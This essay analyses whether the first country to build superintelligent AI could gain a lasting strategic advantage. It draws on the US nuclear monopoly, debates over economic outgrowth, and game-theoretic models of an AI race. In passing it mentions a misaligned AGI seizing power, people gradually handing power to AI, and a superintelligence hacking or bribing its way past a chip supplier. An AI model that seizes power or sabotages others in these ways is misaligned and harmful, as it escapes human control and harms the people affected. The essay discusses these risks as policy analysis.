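At first, the American nuclear monopoly was mostly a matter of knowing how to build bombs, because the United States had few of them. It had about 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to declassified figures. Each early bomb took 39 people more than two days to assemble, and in 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them.

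In May 1949 an American military committee studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, but not to force a surrender or stop the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had far fewer bombs than the plan required.

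Truman couldn't use the bomb to dictate Soviet policy either. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin began to blockade West Berlin that June. Truman supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though these couldn't carry atomic bombs. Fear of American bombs didn't stop Stalin from starting the blockade, but it may have helped to dissuade him from shooting down the transport planes.

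The United States also tried diplomacy. Under the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or manage everything from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Otherwise, it would have had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. In December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

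A few Americans wanted to preserve the US atomic monopoly by force. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. But American planners relied heavily on captured German wartime photographs of the Soviet Union, which couldn't show plants built since the war. An attack would also have required Truman to start another world war just after the last one, against a recent ally. He publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, calling it "the weapon of dictators".

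By then the monopoly was over. Soviet scientists, helped by spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris a few days later. In a report dated 20 September and written without knowledge of the test, the CIA still estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says that Soviet scientists achieved "parity" after about four years, but by then they had tested only one bomb and the Americans had 170. The United States still had a large lead in 1955, with more than 2,000 bombs, roughly ten times the Soviet total. A first strike then could have done much more damage than one during the American monopoly, but Eisenhower's government also considered preventive war and rejected it. That decision is better evidence of restraint than the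 monopoly years, when the United States lacked the bombs for a decisive attack. By 1955, though, Soviet bombers could have hit back at America's allies and perhaps at America itself.

### Where the comparison fails

Atomic bombs didn't help to make more atomic bombs, and the American stockpile grew slowly because the United States had to produce uranium and plutonium in huge plants. A company can copy a trained model onto other chips in hours. A superintelligence might also search for an enemy's hidden factories. The difficulty of finding Soviet ones was one of the main practical obstacles to a preventive attack in the 1940s. If a superintelligence could also disable weapons without killing anyone, as Bostrom imagined, a future president would find it easier to ignore Truman's moral objections.

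In other respects Truman had an easier task. The Soviet Union could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, but its army and size were enough to protect it. China has a large army and hundreds of warheads, so a country that built superintelligence first would start further from dominance than the United States did in 1945.

Truman also lost his nuclear monopoly sooner than he expected. His advisers had thought he had years left, so he could put off deciding whether to wage a preventive war. If Graylin is right that a lead in AI could disappear within weeks or months, a leader with superintelligence would have to decide in that time.

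## Could a lead in economic growth become permanent?

A country wouldn't have to defeat its rivals' nuclear weapons if it could outgrow their economies. Tom Davidson describes this route to a decisive strategic advantage in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. In his scenario, one country automates research and production before the others, its economy grows much faster than theirs, and it eventually produces nearly everything. It wouldn't need to attack anyone or break any international norm, so its rivals might never see an obvious moment to retaliate.

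Suppose a country produces 25 per cent of the world's output, about the American share today. Its output doubles every year, while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent a year. After five years its output is 32 times as large, everyone else's has grown by 16 per cent, and the country produces 90 per cent of the total. If its output grows by 10 per cent a year instead, about the pace of China's long boom, it takes 50 years to reach 90 per cent.

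The argument therefore depends on growth far faster than any large economy has ever achieved. Davidson expects it because AI and robots could remove a limit on today's economies, which can build more machines but can't manufacture more workers. If AI did the thinking and robots did the physical work, a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. *The industrial explosion*, also from Forethought, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. Davidson guesses that the stock of robots and machines would double about once a year soon after AGI, and that it could eventually double in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

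### Growth that accelerates

Rapid growth doesn't widen a lead if everyone grows at the same rate. If country A produces 1.1 units, country B produces 1.0, and both double every year, A stays 10 per cent ahead forever. Davidson's argument requires A to grow faster because it is already bigger. He uses an equation in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output:

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*²

Here *Y* is output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. A country that starts with output *Y*₀ has output *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) at time *t*. The table shows what happens to A and B if B initially grows at 3 per cent a year.

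| *kt* | Year | A's output | B's output | A's output divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 27 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

For most of this time the lead looks unimportant, and then in three years it becomes enormous. But B also reaches 110, in year 33. B is always three years behind, like the second car in Kokotajlo's correction of his own argument.

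In the equation, A's output becomes infinite a few months after year 30, so in reality something has to slow its growth. A reader's comment on *The industrial explosion* mentions an estimate, based on a paper by Epoch, that this kind of growth might multiply output about thirtyfold (1.5 orders of magnitude) before it meets bottlenecks, though the commenter thinks Epoch itself expects more. After thirtyfold growth, A would have 33 units and B would have 8.25. If A then stopped growing, its lead would peak at fourfold and B would catch up about three years later. If A instead kept growing at the rate it had reached, and B later settled at the same rate, A's lead would widen to about twentyfold and stay there. How permanent the lead is therefore depends heavily on how A and B grow after the acceleration ends, which nobody can measure in advance.

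### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

Large countries don't generally grow faster than small ones today. Denmark is small but rich because it can buy machines and ideas from other countries. Davidson accepts that the equation should therefore apply to trading blocs instead of single countries. If the United States, with 25 per cent of world output, stopped trading with other countries, those producing the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country needs more than half of the world's output to refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest of the world.

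He thinks the United States might reach that point. By his figures, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. But the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share only about tripled between 1700 and 1870. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would have exactly 50 per cent of world output. The starting point is also uncertain. The American economy is much larger than China's at market exchange rates, but smaller after adjusting for China's lower prices.

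A group of countries could pass the threshold more easily, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. The Trump administration has organised some of them into *Pax Silica*, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres.

Members of such a bloc would have to worry, like Bostrom's conspirators, that some of them would later do the same to the rest. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The first answer is less convincing than the second, because the Soviet Union and China shared an ideology in 1950 but were shooting at each other by 1969.

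### Who would copy whom

Davidson's biggest doubt is about copying, because the leader has to invent each new technology, while a follower can buy the product and take it apart. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

Those sales could also put most of the new factories abroad. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and German workers could follow instructions from an AI system in Virginia to build robots in a German factory. If several American companies competed to sell this advice, German manufacturers would keep much of the profit, and the German government could tax the rest. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated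 effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks such an effort is most likely if a small group seizes power, or if a bloc led by the United States tries to exclude authoritarian countries.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if the leader's AI does research at a hundred times human speed, German engineers will still need months or years to take a product apart, and by then it will be obsolete. He thought that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. When Davidson pointed out that the robots would be in Germany, Kokotajlo replied that European colonisers had also built many factories and railways on other people's land.

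Davidson and Kokotajlo were partly talking about different situations. Davidson assumed that the Germans would have good AI of their own or could rent it, and Kokotajlo agreed that copying would then be almost as fast as inventing. Whether the Germans could rent it may depend on how many companies sell it. Two American companies with equally good systems would each want German customers, while a single company that had also invented the products would refuse to help anyone copy them. Competition within the leading country could therefore help the follower more than anything the follower does itself.

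The length of the lead matters too. If a country starts with 25 per cent of the world's physical capital and doubles it every year while everyone else's stands still, it will have only 32 per cent after six months. To reach half in that time, its capital would have to double about every four months. Davidson thought it hard to know whether factories could multiply that fast so soon after an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo thought they might, and put the chance that superintelligent systems could build self-replicating nanotechnology within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent.

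Davidson also considered whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion for everyone else, and has nine months before competitors catch up with its AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in that time, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. If its capital doubled once a year, it would need nearly nine years, during which any government could tax it or break it up.

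### Energy, minerals and chips

A robot factory needs electricity, metal and parts. The United States uses energy at a rate of about 3 terawatts, and the world uses about 20. If American energy use rose in step with output, the five doublings in the first example would take it to nearly 100 terawatts, five times what the world uses now. Supplying that much energy with solar farms like today's would require covering an area close to the size of the United States. Better technology would reduce the energy needed for each unit of output, as it has for decades, but it would have to do so extremely quickly to prevent such a large rise in energy use.

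Mines also take a long time to open, usually more than a decade from the discovery of a copper deposit. AI could shorten the surveys and paperwork, and robots could dig around the clock, but someone would still have to build the roads, smelters and power lines before the metal arrived.

No country makes everything it needs either. The most advanced chips depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and on extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Patterson (2026) observes in *AI's Economic Winners* that countries have gained influence over world affairs by controlling narrow but critical resources like these, as well as through their size. Davidson expects ASML to have a strong bargaining position, because it could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence would get around ASML by hacking it, bribing its staff or paying its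 suppliers to work for someone else. But that would be a kind of attack, and outgrowing the world was attractive because it didn't require one.

Davidson thinks a leader could withstand the loss of its suppliers. Suppose a complete break in trade cut everyone's output to a third. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would need 37 years to recover, but one that doubled every year would recover in 19 months. This assumes the leader could go on doubling without the missing parts. If it couldn't make advanced chips without ASML's machines, it would lose some of the AI workforce that was supposed to drive its rapid growth.

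### China's factories

A country could lead in AI models and still come second in production. China accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing, against about 17 per cent for the United States, and generates more than twice as much electricity. The International Federation of Robotics counted about two million industrial robots at work in China in 2024, roughly five times as many as in the United States.

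Epoch found that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months. If capital doubles once a year, a head start of that length multiplies the leader's capital by only 1.5, which wouldn't make up for starting with a fifth of the robots. Today's welding arms can't build other robots by themselves, so their number is only a rough sign of who could expand production fastest. But the factories that use them rely on suppliers of motors, batteries and sensors who would be useful to anyone building a robot economy, and many of those suppliers are in China. Davidson himself thinks China might be the country that passes 50 per cent, especially if superintelligence requires a huge industrial build-up.

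This fits what Chinese companies are doing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers who pursue goals besides building the best model, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because Beijing wants them to. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon.

China can also withhold rare earths, which go into the magnets of electric motors, including those that move a robot's joints. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply, and when it restricted exports in 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop production. The United States could respond by withholding the AI that Chinese factories would need to run without people, but the American advantage may be easier to copy than the Chinese one. A Chinese company can train a better model in months,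 while the United States would probably need years to rebuild a supply chain it has spent decades moving abroad, unless AI makes construction much faster.

### A simulation of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two blocs, one of which gets AGI first. In the model, better AI is used more widely, experience from using it improves the AI, and the extra income buys more hardware. A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first. But if the leader's higher income lets it add hardware faster than the follower, the shortage later protects its lead.

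Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with different assumptions and head starts of three months to two years. In about a fifth of the runs, the forces that close gaps were strong enough for the blocs to converge. In about half, the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the gap tended to widen, but after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

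These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. One number in the model determines whether a technological lead grows or shrinks by itself. He drew it evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so in about five runs out of eight the lead grew by itself from the start. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, 82, or about 5 per cent, ended with a hundredfold gap. In the model, a country can gain an overwhelming economic lead without an intelligence explosion, but under Sytsma's assumptions it seldom does.

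He also tested what happens if the follower restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and construction once the leader is five times richer. This prevented a hundredfold gap in about two thirds of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 per cent of cases with one. A Chinese embargo on minerals would therefore be effective against a slow build-up but much less so against an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out alliances and loss of control, and assumes AI can do every job a person can.

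### Growth today

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The boom in AI investment helped, but building a data centre adds to output even if the centre never recovers its cost. Productivity is a better sign of automation. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 per cent from a year earlier, the low end of its range over the previous two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the United States kept growing at 4.3 per cent and everyone else at 3 per cent, the American share of world output would take about 260 years to rise from 25 to 90 per cent.

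Most forecasts don't come close to the outgrowing scenario either. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, collects estimates of how much AI will raise output. The lowest is about 1 per cent after ten years, and the highest conventional estimate is 45 per cent, which is only about 3.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. A RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 also found that AI agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. If the United States grew at 6.8 per cent a year while other countries stayed at 3 per cent, it would need about 90 years to reach 90 per cent of world output.

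The council also cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated that output would grow by 45 per cent a year if machines could do all human tasks. At that rate the United States would need less than ten years. The forecasts differ so much because the conventional ones are based on AI replacing only some human labour, and the council leaves full AGI outside its analysis. Low growth today is therefore weak evidence against Davidson, who expects the acceleration to begin only after AI and robots can replace people in nearly all work. It does show that research at AI companies can speed up a great deal before the effects are visible in the rest of the economy.

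### Richer and weaker

A country that comes second in growth can still become much richer. In the first example, everyone outside the leading country is 16 per cent richer after five years, and in the second, country B is ten times richer after thirty years. Its people might have better medicine and shorter working weeks than anyone has now. Britain became several times richer per person in the century after the United States overtook it.

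But in the first example, the rest of the world's share of output also falls from 75 per cent to 10 per cent. If the leader then spent 5 per cent of its output on its armed forces, its military budget would be nearly half of everyone else's entire income. In a similar example from Sytsma, the leader produces a hundred times as much as the follower and invests a tenth of its output in hardware. The follower would have to spend its whole output for ten years to match one year of that investment.

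A large economy doesn't automatically bring power. By Maddison's estimates, China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth, yet Britain won the First Opium War two decades later because it had steamships and better guns. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, a gap ten times as large as in Sytsma's hundredfold case. Yet nobody dictates to its government, which has nuclear weapons and a Chinese neighbour that doesn't want it to collapse. Sytsma says that an economic advantage of this kind need not let the leader coerce anyone, and need not be permanent.

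*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence through AGI. It treats the step from AGI to dominance as something that needs explaining. A lead in economic growth could also bring both gains and losses. A leader that sold its AI abroad would earn a great deal and make other countries depend on it, but it would also help them build the factories they needed to catch up. Keeping its AI at home would protect its technology but give foreign customers a reason to buy from someone else.

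Even a follower with a working nuclear deterrent would have trouble stopping the leader from taking resources that belonged to nobody. Davidson thinks a temporary lead could become permanent this way. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest in space could keep growing long after its rivals had run out of room. Without those resources, a leader with 90 per cent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up, but they couldn't catch up with a leader that had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy.

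The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it contains much less about who may use the sunlight there. Other countries might also demand a share of that sunlight in proportion to their economies, and Davidson doesn't know whether the first to arrive could take more. A follower would have to object before the leader had built much, when the dispute would be over a few solar collectors far from Earth and would hardly seem worth risking nuclear war.

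## When fear of coming second makes racing rational

Governments have to decide whether to race before anyone knows whether a lead in AI would last, whether it would defeat a nuclear deterrent, or whether one country could outgrow the rest. They act on what they believe and on what they think their rivals believe. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out which beliefs make racing rational.

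### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the *prisoner's dilemma* in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they stay silent than if they betray each other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* sets out the common case for racing as a game of this kind. The table uses the paper's numbers, with the United States and China as the players. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

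| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so game theorists call it a *dominant* strategy. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. An agreement alone wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds this structure in the familiar argument that if we don't build it, they will.

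A *trust dilemma* needs only slightly different numbers:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States now prefers to hold back too, because 3 is better than 2. It races only if it expects China to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is this kind of game, a trust dilemma. The two governments may still race because each fears the other will, but both would stop if each could be sure the other would too.

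### How the danger of racing changes the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that the first table is wrong. They begin by cutting the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because they think advocates of racing underestimate its dangers. They list five possible catastrophes, and solving alignment would remove only the first, that an AGI with the wrong goals might seize power. Whoever controls an obedient AGI might still misuse it, or a rival might start a preventive war. Many smaller disruptions might add up until societies collapsed, or people might gradually hand over power to AI systems because it was convenient.

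They also point out that much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and that a failed test is of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping.

They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. It might need to be many steps ahead to do so, and rivals could steal its model or sabotage its project.

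The paper concludes that racing is no longer dominant, but its new payoffs give this little support. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 whether it races or not. If China races, the United States still does better by racing. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a government with any doubt about its rival would race. The paper lowers payoffs for catastrophic risk only when both countries race, but a lone racer also runs many of those risks. An easy fix is to lower the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2 for the same reason, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

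Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think no government can be certain of that, because its own choice affects its rival's. An American decision to race would persuade China that racing was necessary, and the United States would then take China's response as proof that its decision had been right.

### More racers, more enmity, more information

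Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the safety level the winner chose, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

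A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who builds the safe AI if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

The table applies their formulas with μ set at 2. It gives the chance of disaster when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

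| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams both make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does more information about capabilities. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting a corner would matter, so it has less reason to take the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how close the runner-up is and has to cut its safety until the runner-up would no longer gain by overtaking it. At maximum enmity, a leader whose capability is 0.3 above the runner-up's chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

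There are exceptions. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 per cent when everyone can see everything. Extra teams can also lower the risk slightly if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

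The result doesn't show that inspections would be harmful. The information in the model is about how capable a rival is, and no team can make its own caution depend on whether the rival is being careful. Inspectors could check whether a rival is being careful, but they would probably learn about its progress too, and a government that discovered it was only slightly behind might be tempted to rush to catch up.

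The model also limits how bad a disaster can be. At maximum enmity, a disaster is only as bad for a team as a rival's success, so the team is indifferent between the world ending and losing the race.

### When catastrophe is worse than total defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. It models two states that each choose to race or pause, and four variables determine what each should do.

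The *capability gap*, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead in computing power, research and other resources. The *winner's advantage*, *W*, is how much better it is to come first than second when no catastrophe occurs. A safe win has a payoff of 1 and a safe loss has a payoff of 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. (*W* plays the same role as Armstrong's enmity.) The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, *C*, has no upper limit, and a catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −*C*. The last variable, σ, controls how strongly a lead or extra haste affects who wins. The paper calls σ technological uncertainty and describes it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the paper's equations somebody always does.

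In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one. The whole 15 per cent therefore comes from racing. The figure is based on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. But those researchers were judging AI in general, not how much danger racing adds.

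Depending on the variables, the two states find themselves in one of four worlds.

| World | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe is so costly that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each prefers to do what it expects the other to do |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner can afford caution, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
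| Preemption | Both race | Each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe |

The appendix gives the values of *C* at which a state should switch from racing to pausing. Let *L* be its chance of losing when both make the same choice, and *k* the factor by which racing alone multiplies its odds of winning. If its rival pauses, it should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − 1/*k*) × *L* − 1

If its rival races, it should pause only when

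*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W*/0.15) × (*k* − 1) × *L* − 1

Both thresholds rise with *W*. The more a state has to lose by coming second, the worse a catastrophe must be before pausing makes sense.

### A simplified symmetric example

Suppose the two states are equally capable. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses wins 90 per cent of the time. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, as before. (These numbers simplify the model and aren't the authors' own.) A state's average payoff is then:

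- if both pause, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − *W*)
- if it races alone, 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) + 0.1 × (1 − *W*)
- if it pauses alone, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.85 × (1 − *W*) − 0.15*C*)
- if both race, 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) + 0.5 × (0.85 × (1 − *W*) − 0.15*C*)

If second place is as bad as Bessent fears, *W* is 1 and the payoffs become:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
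| **State races** | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

When the rival pauses, racing is better if 0.765 − 0.135*C* is more than 0.5, which means *C* is below 0.265/0.135, or about 2. When the rival races, racing is better if 0.425 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.1 − 0.135*C*, which means *C* is below 0.325/0.015, or about 22.

When *C* is below 2, racing is dominant and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. From about 2 to 22 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 22 pausing is dominant. A *C* of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as far below subjection as victory is above it. Most people would probably consider human extinction much worse than that, but a government might not.

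The upper threshold is so high because pausing alone barely reduces the risk of catastrophe. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, the other will probably win anyway, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 13.5 per cent, while the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Critics of a moratorium are therefore right that pausing alone would usually be a mistake, but this is not an objection to both states pausing together.

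These thresholds depend heavily on the 90 per cent figure. Roussel and colleagues draw their charts with σ at 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.1, a lone racer would win about 82 per cent of the time, and the two thresholds would be about 1.6 and 8.9. At 0.2, the racer would win about 68 per cent of the time, and the thresholds would be about 0.8 and 2.2. If rushing improves the chance of winning by less, a much smaller fear of catastrophe is enough to stop a race.

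Within a trust dilemma, the size of *C* determines how much a government needs to trust its rival before it should pause. At *C* = 3, it should pause only if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below one in three. At *C* = 10, it should pause unless it thinks that chance is above 86 per cent, so two governments that took catastrophe that seriously could both pause even if each strongly suspected the other of racing.

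### How a belief can start the race

Now suppose that second place is bad but not ruinous, so that *W* is 0.5.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.75 | 0.4825 − 0.135*C* |
| **State races** | 0.815 − 0.135*C* | 0.6375 − 0.15*C* |

The lower threshold falls to 0.065/0.135, or about 0.5, and the upper one to 0.155/0.015, or about 10. At *C* = 1, a government that thinks second place means subjection should race whatever its rival does. With the same danger from AI, a government that thinks second place is half as bad should pause if its rival will.

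The belief has this effect even if it is false. If *W* is really 0.5 but both governments believe it is 1, both race, and each can expect 0.49 on the true payoffs, compared with 0.75 if both had paused.

Two countries can end up racing even if racing is the dominant strategy for only one of them. Suppose the United States thinks *W* is 1, China thinks it is 0.5, and both put *C* at 1. Racing is the dominant strategy for the United States, so it races. China would have been happy to pause, but once the United States is racing, China does better by racing too. Americans could then point to China's race as evidence that they had been right to start.

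### When one state is ahead

Suppose instead that the frontrunner wins 90 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, and 50 per cent of the time when only the laggard races. Let *W* be 1 and *C* be 4. If the laggard races, the frontrunner gets 0.2 by pausing and 0.165 by racing, so it pauses. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard gets 0.125 by racing and 0.1 by pausing, so it races. This outcome, called Subversion, occurs only in a narrow range in this example, when *C* is between about 3.5 and 4.3.

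When *C* is above 4.3, both states pause. They don't need to trust each other, because the frontrunner would pause whatever its rival did. Between equals, a mutual race remains stable until *C* reaches 22. A large lead therefore makes a race easier to escape, because a frontrunner that pauses still has a good chance of winning and removes much of the danger. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's plan to win a lead and use some of it for safety. But a frontrunner that puts the harm from catastrophe below 3.5 will race even with a large lead.

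### Racing year after year

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the boundary between the two games to one inequality. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and if either hurries, both pay an expected cost *c*. Let *x* be the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

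(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by hurrying while its rival doesn't. If *x* is 0.1 and *A* − *B* is 1, that gain is 0.4. The symmetric example has the same boundary. At *C* = 2, a lone racer has a 13.5 per cent chance of falling from 1 to −2, an average loss of about 0.4.

The models give different results when the danger is very large. In this one, the danger is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country gains no safety by holding back alone, and mutual racing stays stable however terrible AGI might be. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses alone reduces the danger slightly, which makes pausing dominant above 22.

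Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until someone builds AGI. Because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the countries could agree to hold back until one catches the other hurrying, and then both hurry in every round after that. If both knew which round would be the last, each would hurry in that round whatever happened before. Neither could then be punished for hurrying in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier round.

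How well this works depends on how quickly they catch each other cheating. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of AGI in each round, and both paces earn the same money along the way. A cheat has its advantage only until its rival notices. If that takes one round, the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04, so holding back is better if *c* is more than 0.04, compared with 0.4 in the one-off game. If the rival takes five rounds to notice, *c* must be more than about 0.16.

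This is probably too hopeful. The model doesn't carry past progress forward, so a country that cheats for a year loses its head start as soon as its rival responds. A real developer would keep that head start. Companies that release better models sooner also tend to earn more, which makes holding back costlier. But danger may also build up over time. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a series of similar games, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

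### What the models leave out

In these models, each country is a single mind that cares about the national interest. Roussel and colleagues admit that domestic politics also affects what governments do. An American president serves a four-year term, so he can take credit for a lead over China before the next election, while a catastrophe might happen under his successor. Companies also lobby him, and they may gain from a race that leaves the country worse off.

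Leaders may also doubt the danger. If a government thinks racing carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 per cent, the lower threshold in the symmetric example rises from 2 to about 43. One sceptical government can start a race, just as one government that fears subjection can, and its more worried rival then has to decide whether to let it win.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control. They cite polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The public may be growing more concerned while policymakers are not.

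More players would make restraint harder. If five equal states compete at *W* = 1, and racing alone still multiplies a state's odds of winning by nine, the thresholds rise from about 2 and 22 to about 4 and 35. Each state has less chance of winning if it is careful, and its restraint does less to make the world safer.

The race may continue after somebody wins, although Roussel and colleagues assume it stops. A loser that keeps its independence can still build its own superintelligence. If two hasty developers each have an independent 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 28 per cent. When winning brings only a small advantage, countries have less reason to hurry, but more of them remain free to make a fatal mistake.

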